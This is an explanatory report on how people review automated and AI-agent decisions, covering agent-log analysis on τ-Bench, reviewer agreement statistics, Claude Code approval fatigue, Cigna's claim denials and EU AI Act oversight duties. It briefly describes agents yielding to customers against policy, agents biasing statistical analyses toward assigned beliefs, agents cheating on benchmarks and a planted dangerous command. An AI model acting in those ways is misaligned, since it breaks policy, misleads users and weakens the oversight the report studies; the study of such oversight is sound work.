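1. Decide what the analysis is for. It might test whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. A search for agents that delete databases should aim above all to miss none, because such events are rare and people can easily weed out the false alarms. An estimate of how a behaviour affects success needs few errors of either kind.
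2. Confirm that the log contains what the analysis needs. Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without the full instructions it received.
3. Get labels that people have validated. The reader starts with a broad question, reads transcripts to see what could confuse the answer, and narrows the question to a set of exact conditions.
4. Measure how the labels relate to outcomes. If agents cheat almost only in runs that they fail anyway, cheating has hardly inflated the score. The next step is a risk ratio, the success rate with a behaviour divided by the success rate without it. Even a large ratio doesn't prove that the behaviour causes success, because agents may behave differently on easier tasks.

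Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the principles on τ-Bench Airline, a test made by the company Sierra in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. They had logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would complete a task five times out of five.

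They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern suggests a problem with the task or its answer key, because a better agent should otherwise rarely do worse. They used these tasks to write a rubric, which two language models then applied to failed runs. The models could attribute a failure to the test only after confirming that the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and they had to cite evidence from the transcript.

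The researchers checked the tasks by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, so the simulated customer might book a new flight when the task called for something else. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a passenger whose name didn't match the booking. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

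The rise in the average proves little by itself, because dropping tasks that agents fail will raise any average. The two averages imply a score of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so agents hardly ever completed them reliably. The case for excluding them rests on the reasons found in the logs. A team at Amazon had already examined the same test, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. Of the 24 tasks the Amazon team flagged, 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list, which gives those reasons some independent support.

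The logs also showed differences that were not visible in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy didn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores overall, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Whether a language model can do the reading

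Kirgis and colleagues consider an objection. If we can't trust an agent's score until someone has read its logs, and a language model reads them, then someone has to check that model too, and so on. Having a strong model read very long logs several times is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more test runs.

They reply that a model can be an unreliable agent and still a competent grader, because looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They add that the grader needs to read each log only a few times while the researchers refine the rubric, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

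The reply is convincing for behaviour that a rubric can define, such as refusal. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine others. The researchers checked the tasks after seeing the models' lists, which may have influenced their judgments. But Sonnet also flagged all 24 of the Amazon team's tasks, which is better evidence that it misses few faulty ones. A model can therefore list the suspect tasks, and a person can remove those it flagged by mistake.

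Language models read logs less reliably when they have to find out why a run failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the agent and the step responsible for failures in multi-agent systems. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every error in an agent's log. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the type and location of errors. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may do much better.

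Both scores also depend on human labels. In practice, the chain of checks ends at a set of logs that people have labelled by hand, so the labellers' reliability matters.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual reliability check is to have two people label the same logs independently and see how often they agree. The percentage of logs they agree on can be badly misleading when what they are looking for is rare. If two reviewers each flag 5% of 1,000 logs and agree on 92% of the logs, only 10 of the 50 logs that each reviewer flagged were also flagged by the other.

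| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| First reviewer doesn't flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Two people who each flagged 5% of the logs at random, without reading any, would both flag a log 0.25% of the time and both pass it 90.25% of the time. They would therefore agree on 90.5% of the logs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers have used:

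kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.920 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 substantial. If the same two reviewers had each flagged half the logs and still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.84.

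The low value reflects real disagreement between the reviewers. Of the 50 logs that one flagged, the other flagged only ten. If an office employed just one of them, its choice of reviewer would determine whether most of the cases that either would have flagged were questioned.

Some statisticians object that kappa is too harsh when one label is very common, because it can be low even when people agree on nearly everything. Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement in such cases. For the reviewers in the table, that estimate is 9.5% instead of 90.5%, which gives an AC1 of 0.91, compared with a kappa of 0.16 for the same 1,000 logs. A report that gives only one of these figures isn't much use. The four counts in the table are more informative, and the ten out of 50 matters most to someone who wants to catch errors.

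Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured agreement with AC1 and still found it weak. They had AI agents analyse real datasets on disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each. Each reviewer decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust its result, without knowing that an AI had produced the analysis.

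The average AC1 between pairs of reviewers was 0.30, and reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average. If each reviewer passed about that share, an AC1 of 0.30 means two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 57% expected by chance. Kappa would then be only about 0.06.

These reviewers read summaries of the data, the model and the statistical method, with about as much detail as a published article. They would have learned more from the full log. Each agent had tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The researchers had given the agents opposing beliefs, and in the logs the agents' results start out almost the same and diverge round by round. At one point, two agents had nearly identical negative estimates. The agent with anti-immigration instructions took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one with pro-immigration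 instructions attributed its estimate to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response might look reasonable in one transcript, and a reader can see the bias only by comparing the two.

### How experts label agents' logs

Three projects from 2025 show the work involved in labelling agents' logs carefully. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of failures, and Deshpande and colleagues built the TRAIL collection. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed MAST, a classification of the ways multi-agent systems fail.

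| Project | Readers | Logs | Time | Agreement or disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 6 experts | 150 | Over 20 hours per expert | Kappa 0.88 in the final rounds, 0.79 on new systems |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 4 people experienced in software and debugging | 148 | 30–40 minutes per log, or 110–120 with verification | Checkers changed 5.3–5.6% of the steps they reviewed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 experts | 184 | 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per log | Experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels |

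An auditor needs to read the logs of 149 cases for a good chance of seeing an error that occurs in 2% of cases. At half an hour per log, this would take about two working weeks.

The experts in the MAST project reached their high kappa after a lot of discussion. The transcripts ran to 15,000 lines or more, and on top of the reading, the experts spent about ten hours settling their disagreements over 15 of them, or about 40 minutes per transcript. Their kappa of 0.79 on systems they hadn't used to develop the definitions is a better guide to how the definitions work in practice. It also suggests that the discussions produced definitions people could apply elsewhere, which is encouraging for an office that wants its reviewers to agree. A language model applying the same definitions reached 0.77.

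The experts in the Who&When project had the harder task of finding each failed run's decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Several agents might have made mistakes, and the experts had to judge from the log what would have happened without a given mistake. If an agent had searched the web without success, they had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

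Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the logs in three rounds. Each expert first labelled a third of the logs and marked any uncertain labels. The three then discussed those labels until they all agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. Finally, each checked another's work. This probably produced better labels than one person would have, but a consensus reached by discussion doesn't show how often three people working alone would have agreed.

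The TRAIL figures are also weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement from how rarely the checkers changed a label. But the checkers were revising existing labels, as were the radiologists and crowdworkers described earlier, who let errors through. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that readers had marked related errors in different places and that some explanations contradicted the passage they referred to. It also found that two categories, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", overlapped so much that readers had to choose between them arbitrarily. The critics were comparing TRAIL's labels with the output of their own method, so they had some interest in finding fault, but the overlap between the two categories is clear from their definitions.

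Agreement in later projects varies widely with the question and the material.

- In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for the critical error in each run. Their kappa was 0.91 on runs from τ²-Bench and 0.67 on longer runs with more code. The second figure is flattering, because it covers only the 86 runs on which at least two of the three had agreed.
- The researchers behind *CodeTracer* (2026) labelled coding agents' runs themselves, with the correct solution at hand, and had a second person label 15% of them. Kappa for the critical step was 0.73.
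- For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether cooperating agents had grounded their statements, which roughly means checking shared facts instead of assuming them. Kappa was 0.40.

Readers thus seem to agree fairly well on where a run went wrong when they know the right answer and the run is short. They agree much less on a quality such as grounding, which is spread over a whole conversation. Comparisons between projects are rough because the projects also differ in what they count as one step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with software that converts logs from six formats into a uniform list of steps for people or models to label. Two models using it agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. But two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace checking their labels against people's.

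None of these projects tested how many errors a reviewer would find alone. The experts in the Who&When project knew that every run had failed, and TRAIL's logs contained more than five errors each on average. A reviewer of a working system doesn't know whether a log contains any errors. Researchers could measure how well reviewers find errors in that situation by planting some in agent logs. The closest result is from the teaching-video experiment described earlier, but its experts judged an AI system's assessments rather than an agent's log.

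### Blind labels and held-out logs

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who label logs to test a scanner be blind to the scanner's answers and to the result the researchers hope for. Otherwise the labels may drift towards the scanner's, and the scanner will look more accurate than it is. Blinding is simple if the software hides the scanner's column until the reader has saved a label. It is harder when the reader designed the scanner and knows what it tends to flag. That reader can at least read the logs in random order, so that the suspected cases aren't grouped together.

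Dubois and colleagues had one researcher label refusals because a refusal is fairly easy to recognise. For more subjective qualities, such as whether a reply is harmful, they recommend several readers. The organisation can take a majority vote or have the readers discuss their differences, but it should record the separate labels first so that it can calculate how often the readers disagreed.

The readers also need a held-out set of logs that nobody used to write the rubric. People refine a rubric by looking at its mistakes and adding wording to prevent them, so it will do well on the logs they used. Only testing on held-out logs can show whether the wording works on others. If anyone changes the rubric in response to the held-out set, the organisation needs a new set. It should also test again when it switches to a different model as the scanner.

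Kirgis and colleagues advise taking similar numbers of cases from each category for this check, so that rare behaviours are well represented. But a scanner's precision falls as a problem becomes rarer, so the precision measured on such a set won't hold for the full collection of logs. If 95% of a scanner's flags are correct on a set where half the logs contain the problem, only about 28% will be correct when 2% of logs do.

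### Standards that shift during the reading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) found that reviewers often don't know what they are looking for before they begin, though all of this assumes that they do. They built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's output and then checks automated graders against the person's own grades. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira call criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

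The same thing happened two years later in the refusal study, when the researchers realised only after labelling 400 transcripts that giving up could be a form of refusal. The experts in the MAST project needed several rounds to settle their definitions. Changes like these usually improve a rubric, and an office that forbade them would be unable to correct its first version.

Reviewers who change their standard without relabeling old logs can mistake the effect for drift in the system. If a reviewer decides in April that an agent should always confirm a customer's name before changing a booking, the number of logs labeled faulty will jump that month even if the agents behave exactly as before.

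Reviewers can prevent this by recording each change to the rubric with its date and rereading the earlier logs it affects. If there are too many, they can relabel a random sample from each month and compare the months using only those samples. Standards sometimes shift without anyone deciding to change them, for example when a reader becomes more lenient after a week of bad transcripts. Putting a few old logs back into the queue, as suggested earlier for reviewers of single decisions, would reveal these shifts.

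## What observation of deployed review shows

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the errors, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. People who review automated decisions at work have caseloads and supervisors, and their mistakes can cost someone money or leave a child in danger. Their work is harder to assess because usually nobody knows which decisions were wrong, but a software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to find out.

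### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from government records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

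Some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the originals.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, which suggests that the screeners used good judgement.

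Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. Some of the wrongly marked cases may have warranted investigation anyway, since a caller can report something alarming about a family with a low score. Lower on the scale, screeners showed no clear sign of discounting inflated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. In violent crime cases, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient but discounted those that were too harsh.

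The screeners took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after introducing it, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases that the correct score would have marked mandatory.

They could correct the score because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct history where the model had received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, a question they can't answer with their data.

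The evidence has other limits. A "wrong" score is one that differs from the recalculated score, and most of the differences were small. The social workers' findings cover only families the county investigated, so nobody knows how many of the others needed help. Although the screeners corrected individual cases, they don't seem to have realised that the software was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs as well as the score. But they might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the records.

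### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reviewed claims under very different conditions, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023. In a process called PXDX, Cigna's software compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match the list, a company doctor has to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

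At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (advance approval for an expensive treatment), according to a later article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Some doctors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. At four minutes each, the PXDX denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of about 60 doctors for the two months.

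Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment of correctly coded claims, and that the review happens after patients have been treated. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it said that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another.

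If the figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files. The denials could still have been correct, because software can compare two codes reliably. But a doctor who sees only the codes can't tell when the list is wrong for a particular patient. One denied claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the man had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

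Patients are suing Cigna over PXDX in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, but some of the patients can still argue that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law.

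The two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. Both sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way, with further arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

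### Officials who rarely disagree

Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to GISWatch, a digital rights publication, the software gave each entry from an interview a score from 0 to 8 and used the scores to assign a profile. Clerks could change the profile, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet and society research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile.

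In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners declined to investigate 34% of the cases marked mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the county expected its screeners to weigh the score against other information, while the Polish labour ministry wanted clerks to make more standardised decisions.

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Its conclusions go into the report that a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole. The system scores 43 risk factors and, according to an audit, directly affected about 7,713 people's cases as of 2022 (Euronews, 2024). Staff can disagree with it, but their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide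 whether inmates are paroled*. Eticas Foundation, which carried out the audit, says that people mostly seem to accept the result by default.

Prison staff may also agree with RisCanvi because its ratings are usually reasonable. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the system, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Eticas Foundation cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release, in which 42.7% of those RisCanvi rated as medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, since in a group of people who each have a 60% chance of reoffending, about 40% can be expected not to.

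Many prisoners also had no current rating for staff to agree or disagree with. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

Developers who supervise coding agents leave a much fuller record, because the software logs their approvals and interruptions. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked most users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude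 presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who checked each one properly might approve even more. Users may also reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study each saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests they reviewed. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline compares different people, since each tester saw only one such command, but it fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

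The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The article doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.)

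Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives its user more opportunity to interrupt. Claude classified about a third of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users failed to notice.

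Studies of developers suggest that they come to trust agents more and also change how they oversee them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners tended to supervise an agent less as their confidence in it grew, though risk and time pressure also affected how closely they watched. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, which a count of approvals would not include.

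For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. These users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and objected to their output in 45.7%, so they supervised mostly by responding to finished work. When the agent wrote nearly all the code that went into a project, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Yet the agent's code introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared code. The researchers say users may keep more code because it suits their needs better or because they scrutinise it less. The security figures suggest less scrutiny, although the projects may also have differed.

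Some developers do check the code, but in a way that is unlikely to reveal the fault. In the user study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent whose code contained defects that nothing drew to their attention, such as a mistake in handling refunds. In 23 of 71 attempts, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they were given or asking the agent to "check" its solution. Some others saw evidence of the defect but didn't deal with it. Participants checked more effectively in the second round, which suggests that people can learn this with practice.

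### Why an override rate doesn't measure skill

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 30. Reviewer A is right in 25 of those overrides and reviewer B in 5.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 25 | 45 |
| Right decisions overturned | 5 | 25 |
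| Wrong decisions after the review | 30 | 70 |

Reviewers A and B each override 30 of 1,000 decisions, a rate of 3%. A reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 30, while B increases it to 70, so the office would do better without B. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 2.6 for A and 0.7 for B. B still has some skill, since B corrects five errors and 30 random overrides would correct only one or two on average.

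Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

The rate also depends on the system and on whose interventions are counted. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in decisions about US defendants awaiting trial, notes that both pretrial officers and judges can override a risk assessment. A count of judges' overrides alone would omit those made by officers.

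An override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors people have corrected. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of them corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

An office can check whether overrides are right by comparing them with later outcomes. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied US federal officers who supervise people after a conviction and can depart from a tool's rating of the risk of reoffending. The officers' overrides did not improve prediction. But outcomes are often available only for some cases. For example, if a prisoner is denied parole, no one can observe whether release would have been safe.

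Independent re-review avoids this problem. A second qualified person uses the files to decide a random sample of cases, without seeing the system's answer or the first reviewer's. Re-reading the 30 overrides each made would be enough to tell reviewer A from reviewer B, but estimating how many errors each missed would take much longer, because each confirmed 970 decisions.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, nobody would re-examine about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials.

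An office can also test reviewers with deliberately planted errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. If reviewer A catches half of all errors and reviewer B catches a tenth, giving each about 20 planted errors would give the office an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Whether a human check can make matters worse

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found evidence suggesting that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore give flawed systems unearned legitimacy, which can help bring them into use, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

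In the Polish system, clerks formally had the final say but hardly ever used it. Green has made a similar point about decisions to ban Gmail accounts. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says that the people who oversee such systems have many cases to review and little time to do it.

He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency could adopt the system only after the public had democratically reviewed and approved this justification.

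The Allegheny screeners are the best counterexample to Green's first criticism, that people in general can't oversee algorithms. They caught errors, and they had independent information, time to consult it and the authority to disagree. The Polish clerks lacked time, and by ProPublica's account Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor the patients' files. All three groups would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to make the final decision, so Green's second criticism still applies to it.

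The Allegheny case also shows why agencies would still need reviewers under Green's proposal. The fault affected scores while the tool was in use, so a review before adoption might well have missed it, and the screeners limited the harm.

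## What the law asks of reviewers and records

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act sets duties on logging, design and the choice of overseers, so having a person make the final decision is not enough to comply. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the amended text.

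The Act generally treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes deciding who gets public benefits and identifying people remotely by their faces. Some systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, are also high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented benefits example, the software company would be the provider and the office would be the deployer.

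### Duties and dates

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of their staff | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build systems that log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | The same two dates |
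| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same two dates |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same two dates |

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. Nobody has to comply with Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26 yet, so there is no enforcement record.

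A system already in use on the starting date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. If the invented office is a public authority and keeps its present model, its reviewers may have to wait almost four years for the protection of Article 26.

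The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, and under Article 4 they needn't guarantee any specific level for any individual. The old wording may have been hard to enforce because it didn't define "sufficient", but it did refer to a level that staff should reach. A separate requirement still applies that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary training.

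### What a log has to record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list any fields that logs must contain, such as the score, the threshold, the model version or the reviewer's name. A supervisor could argue that it still requires these because nobody can monitor a benefits model without them. But the provider initially chooses what to log, and the office may discover what is missing only when someone asks why two similar claimants got different answers.

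The six-month minimum is also too short for some of the work reviewers do. The mix of claims may well vary with the season, but an office that keeps logs for only six months can't compare this January with last January. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, while data protection law may require earlier deletion. Each organisation only has to keep the logs it controls, so someone investigating an AI agent may have to ask several companies for their logs.

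Article 13 could help reviewers more than either rule, because it covers the instructions that come with the system. These must state the accuracy the deployer can expect and the known circumstances that may reduce it. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A reviewer who knows that a system is wrong in about 2% of cases would expect about 10 errors in 500, and so has reason to look again after finding none.

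The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The log must at least record:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

This minimum doesn't include the input data from searches that found no match. An auditor could therefore check for false matches, but might have no way to check for missed ones.

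### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14, a provider has to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
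- intervene or stop the system safely.

Most of this list matches two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: knowledge of the situation and the power to change it. Article 14 contains little about self-control beyond its reference to automation bias, and nothing about whether overseers want to reduce the risk.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal, since a warning alone did little for the students in the Berlin spacecraft experiment.

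The rule is again stricter for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

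A second checker helps more when their mistakes are independent of the first checker's. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of them. If the second checker always makes the same mistakes as the first, both will confirm 20%. Adding a second checker can also cause more true matches to be rejected, because either checker can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, independent checkers will together reject 19%.

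Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second checker may see the first one's answer. The EDPS distinguishes between checking in sequence, where the second person reviews the first one's decision, and checking in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. It considers parallel checking better at preventing the first judgement from influencing the second. That seems right, because people readily accept wrong advice from colleagues.

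Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. This could make reviewers' reports more effective, because a report of a serious pattern of errors gives the office a legal reason to act. But it also gives a manager who doesn't want to suspend the system a reason to discourage such reports.

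### What the Act leaves open

The Act sets no competence test for overseers, no minimum hours of training and no share of errors that they must catch. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and its provider to declare that level and how it was measured, but nobody has to measure or declare the accuracy of the people who check the system.

The Act could have required each deployer to measure how well its reviewers find errors, without setting one detection rate for all of them. A single rate would fit poorly because the same articles cover exam grading, border control and medical devices, where missed errors do very different amounts of harm. An office that had to reach 80% might also choose seeded errors that were easy to find. As the Act stands, an office might be able to claim that it has complied by giving its reviewers a short course and a job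 title.

Human oversight can fail even where the law requires it. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from AI systems, one of which was designed to reduce bias and one of which wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Training in how the software works would probably not have changed that preference.

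### Guidance from supervisors

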